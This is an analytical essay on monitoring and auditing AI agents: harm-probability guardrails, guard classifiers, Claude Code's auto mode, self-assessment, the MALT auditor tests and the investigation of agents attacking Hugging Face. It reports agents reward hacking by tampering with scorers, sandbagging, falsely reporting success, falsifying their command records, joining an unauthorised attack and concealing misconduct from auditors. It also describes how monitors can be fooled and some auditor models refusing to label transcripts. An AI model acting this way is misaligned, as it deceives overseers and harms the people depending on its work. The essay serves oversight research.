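Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many errors that all serve the same plan. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually makes 100 healthy users ill by sending each of them 100 critical messages. For this to happen, its guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make every error is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and real errors would be far from independent.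 A predictor that fails to recognise one style of manipulation will probably miss it with all 100 users.

A single wrong verdict is enough to let an agent delete a database with no backup. By the same rough calculation, one predictor in 100 would make that error. The argument for a small *R* covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it applies much better to a slow campaign than to the sudden, irreversible commands that a coding agent's monitor has to catch.

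An agent could also supply the coordination itself by learning which actions the predictor misjudges and building a plan that exploits these scattered, unintended errors. The theorem doesn't cover questions designed to fool the predictor or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger against the ideal posterior, so a predictor that misses a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no sign of that hazard.

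The theorem does support the narrower claim that, if *C* and *R* are small, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that steers the world towards serious harm through a long series of false reports. The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't need the assumption about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as the ideal one. This result gives no protection during training, when the predictor is still some way from the ideal.

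The authors also describe a test of their claim that *R* is small. Researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

### Short answers and missing goals

A list of permitted answers blocks dangerous messages whatever the oracle's goals, but it doesn't prevent the oracle from falsely answering "safe". A predictor without goals would have no motive to give a false answer, though nobody can confirm from its answers alone that it has no goals. Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would train the AI inside the box, so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences.

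A company could use both precautions. If the training fails and the predictor does have goals, a score from 0 to 100 still limits it to fewer than seven bits. A predictor without goals is unlikely to have chosen an answer because it was dangerous, even if the answer is more dangerous than its length suggested.

The two precautions conflict over explanations. A model may contain information that its answers don't reveal, and the 2026 paper partly addresses this by having the predictor state the reasons for its estimates so that people can audit them. But those reasons are free text, which gives a dishonest system thousands of bits to use. A company could have a program check the reasons for consistency and show engineers only the score, but the engineers would then miss much of what a human reader might notice, such as a consistent explanation of the wrong database.

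### From paper to working guardrail

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In LawZero's announcement of the safety paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a senior director calls Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring frontier systems. That claim goes well beyond the paper, which doesn't cover hostile questions or the safety of agents built around the predictor. A monitor for frontier agents would have to deal with both. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (September 2026) describes the predictor more cautiously, as one layer of protection to combine with independent verification and operational controls.

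The announcement describes proposed experiments to test the team's assumptions but reports no results. At the end of July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. The research on LawZero's website includes a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no test of a guardrail. In November, Be Giant still described the system as one researchers were building.

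The exploding bandit therefore remains the main experimental evidence for the approach, and it used only 1,024 theories, exact posteriors and an agent that wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers could test the short-term version without waiting for the rest of the plan. They could fine-tune an existing model to estimate the probability of harm and run it on the same recorded actions as an ordinary monitor, including some that an agent designed to get past it.

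## From a score to a decision

A 3 per cent chance of harm is far too high for deleting a company's only customer database, but acceptable for deleting a temporary file. To turn an estimate into a decision, a company also has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, C_F the cost of a false alarm, and C_M the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Allowing is a mistake only if the action is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

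p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If wrongly blocking the deletion of "orders_old" wastes $50 of an engineer's time and wrongly allowing it costs the company $50,000, the threshold is 50 / 50,050. The company should therefore block the deletion if the chance of harm is above about one in a thousand. A threshold of 0.1 would make sense only if a miss cost nine times as much as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.8 would require a false alarm to cost four times as much as a miss, and few companies would say that is true of their databases. If a company blocks only at scores above 80 out of 100 and is happy with the results, its monitor's scores probably aren't probabilities of harm.

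Many companies can also ask a person to review the action. If a review costs C_R and the reviewer is always right, review is cheaper than allowing when p is above C_R / C_M, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − C_R / C_F. With a $5 review, the company in the example should send every deletion with a risk between 0.0001 and 0.9 to a person. Real reviewers get tired and make mistakes, so the range worth reviewing is narrower.

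*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of safety checks for chatbots in Bangla, uses a policy with these three outcomes. The policy refuses a prompt if its probability of being unsafe is at least 0.43. It sends a remaining prompt to human review if no category has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. A prompt that is 30 per cent likely to be unsafe and 70 per cent likely to be safe is therefore allowed without review. Allowing it does less expected harm than refusing it only if a miss is less than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. The policy reserves human review for prompts whose classification is uncertain, and these aren't always the ones where a mistake would be very harmful.

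### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 80 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable actions. Only 80 of its 10,079 flags, about 0.8 per cent, are correct.

A second check could review only the flagged actions and raise an alarm only when it also flags them. In this example, it has a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The combined result depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

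| Checks | Bad actions flagged | Acceptable actions flagged | Share of flags that are right | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 72 | 100 | 42% | 72% |
| Two checks, a tenth of the false alarms in common | 72 | 1,000 | 7% | 72% |
| Two checks, the second repeating the first one's errors | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 80% |

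A second check with independent errors raises the share of correct flags about fiftyfold but causes eight actions to be missed. If it repeats even a tenth of the first check's false alarms, most of that gain disappears.

Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the monitor on its coding agent Claude Code, show how much a monitor's errors can overlap with a human reviewer's. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers rejected only 6. They would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Letting either the tester or the monitor veto a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers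 weren't working on their own projects, so engineers protecting their own code might catch more of the commands that the monitor misses.

A flag that is right 0.8 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on. By the threshold rule, blocking every flagged action is worthwhile if a miss does more than 125 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily could when an irreplaceable database is at risk. The same flags are nearly useless for choosing which cases engineers should review, because they would have to open about 126 cases to find each bad one.

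Companies therefore review in stages when harm is extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million stored transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into outside systems. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read. The search found four incidents, all already known. The scan and Claude looked for different things, which helps keep the two stages from sharing errors. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a staged system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a human response.

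### Guard classifiers

Chatbots had short-answer judges before coding agents did. A *guard classifier* reads a user's prompt or a model's reply and labels it safe or unsafe. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard established this pattern in 2023. Llama Guard is a language model that reads the text with a list of hazards and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories the text violates. Users can change the list without retraining the model. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the second and third versions, which Meta released in 2024, as giving the same kind of answer. Other developers followed with ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard.

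A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If the next token has to be a verdict, software can use these probabilities as a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where "Yes" means unsafe. In the tests in *DARWIN* (2026), ShieldGemma counts a prompt as unsafe if "Yes" is more probable than "No". That is a threshold of one half, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly. A company that reads the score can choose its own threshold. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.94, the label is "No" but the score is about 0.021, far above the one-in-a-thousand threshold for deleting "orders_old".

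The score is the probability that the model will write a certain word, which may be quite different from the probability of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this gap in two guards, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. They were among the best at separating unsafe texts from safe ones, but did worse on the squared-error and logarithmic penalties, which measure how close the probabilities come to the truth. LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text by how well a model can reconstruct it under each label, did well on both. Its labels were barely better than WildGuard's, scoring 84.91 to WildGuard's 84.83 on a standard accuracy measure, so a company that compared only the labels wouldn't have noticed the difference in the probabilities.

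*ProbGuard* (2026) argues against labelling a half-finished reply safe or unsafe, because the same opening may lead to either. It defines the risk as the probability that the rest of the reply will be unsafe, and estimates this by having the model continue the reply several times. This method's average squared error was about 80 per cent lower than that of the best alternative.

Probabilities that are accurate on one set of texts can be wrong on another. Suppose half the texts in a guard's test set are unsafe, and 80 per cent of those that score 0.8 are unsafe. The evidence behind that score multiplies the odds that a text is unsafe by four. If only 1 in 10,000 of a company's real cases is unsafe, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 0.04 per cent. The company has to correct for its own base rate before it applies the threshold rule, because the uncorrected score overstates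 the risk by a factor of about 2,000.

A newer design, *PGuard* (November 2026), replaces the single verdict with a probability for each category of harm. It computes these probabilities at every token from the internal state of the model it guards, as that model writes, and compares each one with that category's own threshold. Prompts and replies have separate thresholds, as do text and images. An optional second tier sends only flagged content to a slower guard that reasons about it.

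A reply of 500 tokens comes with 500 scores in each category, which is far more than a few bits, but most of that information needn't be passed on. If a flag's only effect is to cut the reply short, the user learns at most where it was cut, or that it wasn't. That makes 501 possibilities, or about 9 bits.

### Auto mode

Most of Claude Code's actions never reach its monitor. According to Anthropic, file reads and searches skip the monitor because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because users can review them through version control. The monitor judges the rest, such as shell commands and web requests.

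This sorting raises the base rate of bad actions among those that remain. If it removed nine tenths of all actions and none of the bad ones, the base rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The share of the 80 per cent monitor's flags that are correct would then rise from 0.8 to about 7 per cent, without any improvement in the monitor.

Neither stage of the monitor has a numerical threshold. Instead, the yes/no stage is instructed to err towards blocking, which serves the same purpose. This makes sense under the threshold rule because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check by the reasoning stage, while a miss is final because no later stage checks the action. The reasoning stage gets the same input with a different final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation and the second check adds little. A false alarm at the reasoning stage makes the agent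 retry.

In Anthropic's tests, the yes/no stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions, compared with 17 per cent for both stages together. The reasoning stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but also 11 per cent of the correct flags. If 1 in 10,000 of the actions that reach the monitor were bad, about 2 per cent of the actions it finally blocked would be bad. Blocking would still be worthwhile if missing a bad action is more than about fifty times as harmful as a retry.

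In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for a tidier set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. More reasoning doesn't easily fix this, because the user's words may not show whether they agreed. Anthropic also tried a version that was given only the agent's commands. It missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

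Some later changes give the monitor better evidence. For instance, when a command could discard unsaved work, the monitor now sees what work could be lost. Other changes stop the monitor from weighing the consequences of certain actions itself. Anthropic has put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the monitor should never approve, so users who want to do this have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

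Auto mode is very nearly a pure few-bit monitor for the 91.5 per cent of ordinary actions that the yes/no stage clears, because that stage answers in one word. When that stage flags an action, the reasoning stage writes as much as it needs to. If the reasoning stage confirms the block, it also sends the agent a written reason, which a pure few-bit monitor couldn't do.

### A model that assesses itself

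Anthropic also has Claude judge its own conversations, mainly to find people who misuse it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, after each of Claude's replies, adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then flags whether a request was potentially harmful, names the kind of harm, gives a priority score for human review, notes whether it refused, and explains its assessment in one sentence.

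Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the whole conversation. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it adds less than 2 per cent to the computing needed for replies, whereas having a separate model reread everything can add nearly a quarter.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78 per cent of potentially harmful conversations and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with a stronger classifier. The catch rate leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed, so the true rate could be lower than 78 per cent. Some of the false alarms may also be harmful conversations that only self-assessment flagged.

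According to the article on 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from a stronger model's examples, so it may also have learned that model's blind spots. But it learned more than a list of forbidden topics. When researchers left fraud out of the training examples, the resulting model still caught at least 80 per cent of it. Among four models tested at the same false-alarm rate, the smallest caught about 16 per cent of violations and the largest 96 per cent.

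Self-assessment flags conversations but doesn't block anything. Each night the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Grouping also helps with the base-rate problem. If an innocent customer has 100 conversations in a day and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more flags is about 0.3 per cent. A customer with 20 harmful conversations among the 100 would get about 16 flags. In practice, false flags will cluster too, because a crime novelist or a security tester can trigger the same one all day. Administrators can deal with some of these cases by telling the model which security research they have authorised.

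Unlike in the usual design, the model being monitored is also the judge. This is reasonable for detecting misuse by customers, since the model has no obvious interest in protecting a fraudster. Its assessments are much weaker evidence about its own conduct. Self-assessment has recorded agents going beyond their instructions, so it can catch an honest agent that oversteps. But a model that deceives people in its replies could also lie in its assessments. To cover for that model, a separate monitor would have to be dishonest too, and work out when to help.

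### What the extra text is for

Most of these systems return more than a flag or a score.

| Design | What it returns | Which system judges | Use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure few-bit monitor | One flag or score | A separate model | Block or allow |
| Llama Guard | A flag and the violated categories | A separate model | Chosen by whoever installs it |
| PGuard | A probability for each category at every token | A classifier reading the guarded model's internal state | Flag, or pass to a slower guard |
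| Auto mode | One word; if it blocks, also a reason | A separate model | Block or allow |
| Self-assessment | Flag, kind of harm, priority, refusal and one sentence | The model under judgment | Rank cases for people |

The additions save reviewers time. A person with 172 flagged cases and no other information has to read each one from the beginning. Categories make it possible to send each case to somebody who knows the subject. Priority scores let reviewers start with the worst cases, which are also the ones self-assessment catches most reliably. A sentence of explanation lets the reviewer go straight to the suspicious part, and often makes a false alarm obvious at a glance.

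These additions loosen the restriction by very different amounts. Suppose self-assessment had 20 kinds of harm and 10 levels of priority. With the two yes/no fields, there would be 800 possible answers, or just under 10 bits. Somebody could read all 800 in advance, as the low-bandwidth oracle's list of permitted answers requires. A 25-word sentence adds about 150 bits, and nobody can check every sentence the model might write.

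The sentence also lets the judge argue, and a reviewer in a hurry may accept a plausible reason instead of checking the record. A dishonest judge could use the sentence to make an innocent customer look guilty, or to send an investigator after the wrong part of a real case.

A company could keep much of the benefit by replacing the sentence with the number of the message that led to the flag. In a conversation of 200 messages, that takes fewer than 8 bits. The reviewer knows where to look and has to form an opinion from the message itself. This works less well when the messages are harmful only in combination. The judge could then return three or four numbers, but the reviewer would have to work out the connection without help.

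## Auditing records and whole models

An auditor doesn't block actions, so a false alarm wastes a reader's time but doesn't disrupt the agent's work. Auditing also avoids two of the problems with scoring a monitor. The actions have already run, so their consequences can be investigated, and the verdict can't change the outcome it describes.

Audits may also differ in their aim. A company that wants to know which agent deleted a customer's database needs the right transcript. A company deciding whether to give its agents access to databases may only need to know how often they exceed their instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) estimated rates of this kind from 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded oversight in around 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test that it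 had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

An auditor can misjudge many individual sessions and still estimate a rate well if its error rate in each direction is known.

### Auditors on labelled transcripts

Measuring an auditor's errors requires records that people have already judged. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a collection called MALT for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Most of the misbehaviour in it is either *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by cheating (for example, by tampering with the scoring program), or *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

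METR found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or refuse them on a pretext. A second model then edited the recorded reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. This produced most of the collection's 1,505 prompted cases. People reviewed every bad transcript and 1,014 good ones.

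The auditors in METR's tests were ordinary language models that returned a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5 per cent of good transcripts. At that false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the auditor made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code.

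Most of the models rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, so a yes-or-no flag would have lost little information. The written reasons weren't always much help either. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. An auditor built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this a 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers, which would have made a reviewer who relied on the explanation more confident in the wrong score.

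A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With false alarms again at 5 per cent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Every auditor recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the scoring function to pass whatever it submitted. Because METR's transcripts all come from test tasks, Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset of risky things that agents had done while working for real users.

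OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to summarise the same study, puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98 per cent. METR's 87 per cent was also for its best auditor, and with 103 cases, chance alone would move that figure by only six or seven points. The two studies may not have used the same cases, since METR publicly released only 7,179 of the transcripts. Detection of sandbagging hardly improved in a year of new models, possibly because some of the cases still missed leave no trace in the transcript.

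The sandbagging figure is also the less trustworthy of the two. It measures how well auditors spot models that are told to sabotage and often do so clumsily. METR warns that a model sandbagging of its own accord might just behave like a weaker model, and that auditors might have to compare its results across many tasks to notice.

Two of the newest models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have gotten labels from them, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Refusals can bias an audit that needs a short verdict on every record. If an auditor declines to judge the transcripts that look most like hacking, hacking will be rarer among the transcripts it does judge than in the full set. The permitted answers therefore have to include "refused", and people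 have to read some of the transcripts that get that answer.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important. According to OpenTools, reviewers would face 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with an 80 per cent catch rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 4 per cent of the transcripts contained misbehaviour.

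### From a flag rate to a true rate

The reason that rates are easier is a matter of arithmetic. An auditor's flags come from two sources, the bad transcripts it catches and the good ones it flags by mistake:

flag rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

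Suppose an auditor with an 80 per cent catch rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags 700 of 10,000 transcripts. The estimated share of bad transcripts is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2.7 per cent, give or take 0.7 points for sampling error. That is about 267 bad transcripts, of which the auditor caught about 213 and missed about 53, while flagging about 487 good ones. The list of flagged transcripts is therefore mostly wrong and omits a fifth of the bad ones, but the estimated rate corrects for both errors without identifying which transcripts they affect.

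The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it.

| Assumed catch rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% |

A mistake of ten points in the catch rate barely changes the estimate, but a mistake of one point in the false-alarm rate halves it. Even MALT is too small to measure the false-alarm rate that precisely. With 1,014 good transcripts, a measured rate of 5 per cent could be off by 1.3 points in either direction, which shifts the estimated true rate by about 1.7 points. Reducing this error to the size of the sampling error would take roughly 7,000 human-checked good transcripts. That would be enough only if the auditor erred as often on a company's own records as on METR's test tasks, which is unlikely.

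A stricter threshold makes the estimate less sensitive to error in the assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose the same auditor, set to flag fewer transcripts, catches only 60 per cent of bad ones but wrongly flags just 1 per cent of good ones. If the false-alarm rate is really 1.2 per cent, a fifth higher than assumed, as in the earlier example, the corrected estimate falls only from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent. A company that wants to estimate how common bad transcripts are should therefore set its auditor to miss more of them than it would accept when looking for individual cases.

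The company can also have people read some of the flagged transcripts. If they check 200 of the 700 flags, picked at random, they should find about 61 that are right. The company can then estimate how many of all 700 are right and divide by the catch rate, without using the false-alarm rate. This gives an estimate that 2.7 per cent of the 10,000 transcripts are bad, give or take 0.6 points. Reading 200 transcripts picked at random from all 10,000 would turn up only about five bad ones and leave a margin of 2.2 points. The same amount of human reading therefore gives a much more precise estimate when combined with the auditor's one-bit verdicts. The estimate still depends on the catch rate, because reading flagged transcripts can't show what the auditor missed.

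MALT's labels can't directly give the true rate of misbehaviour. METR searched for misbehaviour by keyword and by following up suspicious scores, and it created most of the sandbagging examples itself. It warns that the share of bad transcripts in MALT isn't a meaningful base rate.

### What the Hugging Face investigators needed

The people who investigated July's attack on Hugging Face had far more text and no labels. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

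The investigators handed most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI, which also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI also had to switch off the filters that block cybersecurity work because they were interfering with the investigation. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

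METR says it doesn't fully trust those pages. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analyst review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

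GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

METR could have done much of the counting with short verdicts. It ran twelve sweeps through the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people. For every relevant passage, the model wrote an explanation, gave a rating from 1 to 5 and justified the rating. Yet some of the most important results are counts, like the 700 agents that joined the attack. A yes or no on all twelve behaviours for each of 1,300 transcripts comes to 15,600 bits, while a thousand pages of 500 words hold about three million bits. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security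 checks, so a reliable count of those behaviours might have been more useful than the prose.

The counts would still have needed error rates. A sweep for agents that had falsified the record of their own commands found 96 transcripts, but METR knows of several the sweep missed, including the one from the agent that founded the message board. Checking a random hundred of the unflagged transcripts would have given some idea of how many more were missed. The wording of the question mattered at least as much. About 20 per cent of the agents counted as interested in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow reading, and about 50 per cent under looser criteria.

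Other questions have answers that are short and easy to check. To find out whether its set of transcripts was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and had an analyst search for the agent that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action behind 93 and linked six more to an agent in the set. Each of the 93 answers is a location in a transcript, so anyone can look it up. However, an analyst that chooses which locations to show people can still mislead them by leaving others out.

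I doubt that short verdicts could have uncovered what had happened. The agents went after Hugging Face largely because they thought OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. There was no such check. A yes/no question about this motive would have been easy to write, but only for someone who already suspected it. Similarly, an early sweep for deception missed the falsified commands. METR found them in follow-up work and only then wrote a sweep to count them. Investigators in cases like this need free text to find out what to ask, and the few-bit format becomes useful once they have their questions.

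Judges that read one transcript at a time also miss failures that are visible only when several are compared, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. On the message board, some agents deliberately wrecked their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. In a single transcript, that might look like an accident.

### When agents expect an audit

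The agents at OpenAI expected somebody to read their transcripts, and they responded mostly by trying to hide what they had done. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies when random audits can prevent misconduct and when they only lead agents to conceal it.

The starting point is an old result from the economics of crime, that a penalty deters if its expected size exceeds the gain. Let *q* be the chance of an audit, *s* the penalty and *g* the gain from misbehaving. An imperfect auditor sometimes penalises honest agents as well, so what counts is the extra risk that an agent runs by misbehaving:

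q × (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × s > g.

If the company audits 1 per cent of sessions with the 80 per cent auditor, the penalty has to be more than 133 times the gain. With people, such penalties soon exceed what anybody can pay. Gans and Holden note that an AI provider writes its agents' training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. They find that rare audits can then deter every type of agent, as long as the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance which sessions the company will audit.

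An agent that can always wipe its record faces the same risk of punishment whether it misbehaves or not, so no penalty is large enough to deter it. The provider then has to make concealment harder or make misconduct less rewarding, for instance by giving agents credit for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible.

Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden, which makes prevalence harder to estimate. If audits become stricter and the flag rate falls, agents may be behaving better, or the catch rate may have dropped because only the careful offenders remain. A company that keeps using last year's catch rate in the formula will report an improvement in both cases. To update that rate, it needs new test cases from agents trying to get past the current auditor.

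### A verdict on a whole model

With 10,000 transcripts, an auditor's mistakes can be corrected on average. This doesn't help someone deciding whether one particular model is hiding its abilities, because they get only a single verdict.

In an *auditing game*, one team prepares a set of models, some of them secretly trained to underperform, and another team tries to identify those models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditing team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity did better, but the opposing team could train models to behave in ways that misled the classifiers.

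Retraining worked best. After further training on one correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently showed their full ability. But the training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a one-bit verdict based on a large jump in score would have produced false accusations.

In the short term, the study recommends that developers do this training anyway, on tasks like those in the evaluation, to remove any sandbagging. They can then measure the model's abilities better without knowing whether it was sandbagging, which nobody can determine reliably. This is a sensible approach, but it works only because the training does little harm to a model that wasn't sandbagging. Withdrawing such a model from use would do more harm.

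### Pass or fail for a secret system

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI was the company under examination, and it also had secrets to protect. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to appear word for word in the public version. It also removed details such as the size of the agents' computing budgets. Limiting an auditor's report to "pass" or "fail" can make it easier to agree on what to publish, since such a verdict reveals little. The limit then serves to protect the audited party from the auditor rather than the public from a manipulative oracle.

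Arms control inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a genuine nuclear warhead without seeing its design, which the owner must keep secret. One solution is an *information barrier*, a sealed box containing a detector and a computer. The detector measures the object's radiation, the computer compares the reading with what a warhead should produce, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. Both sides have to trust the box. The owner worries that it might store or leak the measurements, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green.

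*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that never records the secret. The owner secretly gives each detector in a grid a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. The inspector then sends neutrons through the object onto the grid. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot, the starting count there is 700. A genuine warhead therefore produces a flat image containing only random noise. A hoax that lets 400 neutrons through at that spot produces a count of 1,100, well outside the normal variation of about 32.

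The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the hoax. To prevent this, the owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the object and which on a reference warhead known to be real. A set that suits the hoax gives the wrong total on the real warhead. A cheating owner passes one round at most half the time, and ten rounds at most about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the owner makes an honest mistake, the image is no longer flat and reveals something about the design.

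AI audits have no equivalent of the neutron beam, because their questions are about what a text means. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, suggests using a capable AI model as a trusted go-between. A regulator and an AI company might agree on a model, a question and the permitted answers. The company would load its agents' transcripts, the model would read them and return "pass" or "fail", and the system would keep no memory of the session. This arrangement, which the paper calls a Trusted Capable Model Environment, requires limits on what goes in and out, explicit control over where information flows, and a model that retains nothing between uses.

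Cryptographers can compute some answers from secret data without trusting a go-between, but running a large language model this way takes a lot of computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which takes up the same idea, cites several attempts. One, Puma, needed about five minutes in 2023 to produce a single token from a model with seven billion parameters. The paper also cites work on attestation, which lets an outsider verify properties of a model without seeing everything inside it. A regulator would need something like this to be sure that the agreed model had done the reading.

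Even then, the regulator can't see the evidence, and the company chooses what to load. The company could plant a sentence in its transcripts telling the auditor to answer "pass". The regulator could add some known-bad transcripts to check that the auditor doesn't pass everything, but this wouldn't expose an auditor that passes only records containing a secret phrase. The company could also leave out the worst transcripts. METR had this problem without anybody acting in bad faith. The roughly 285 transcripts it first worked with covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, which it discovered by tracing messages from the board back to their authors. An inspector who received only a verdict on those transcripts couldn't have traced the messages.

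The company has to watch the number of questions, because even short answers can reveal a lot together. Seven yes/no answers about the computing power behind a training run could narrow the figure to less than 1 per cent of its original range. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions before the first answer is given.

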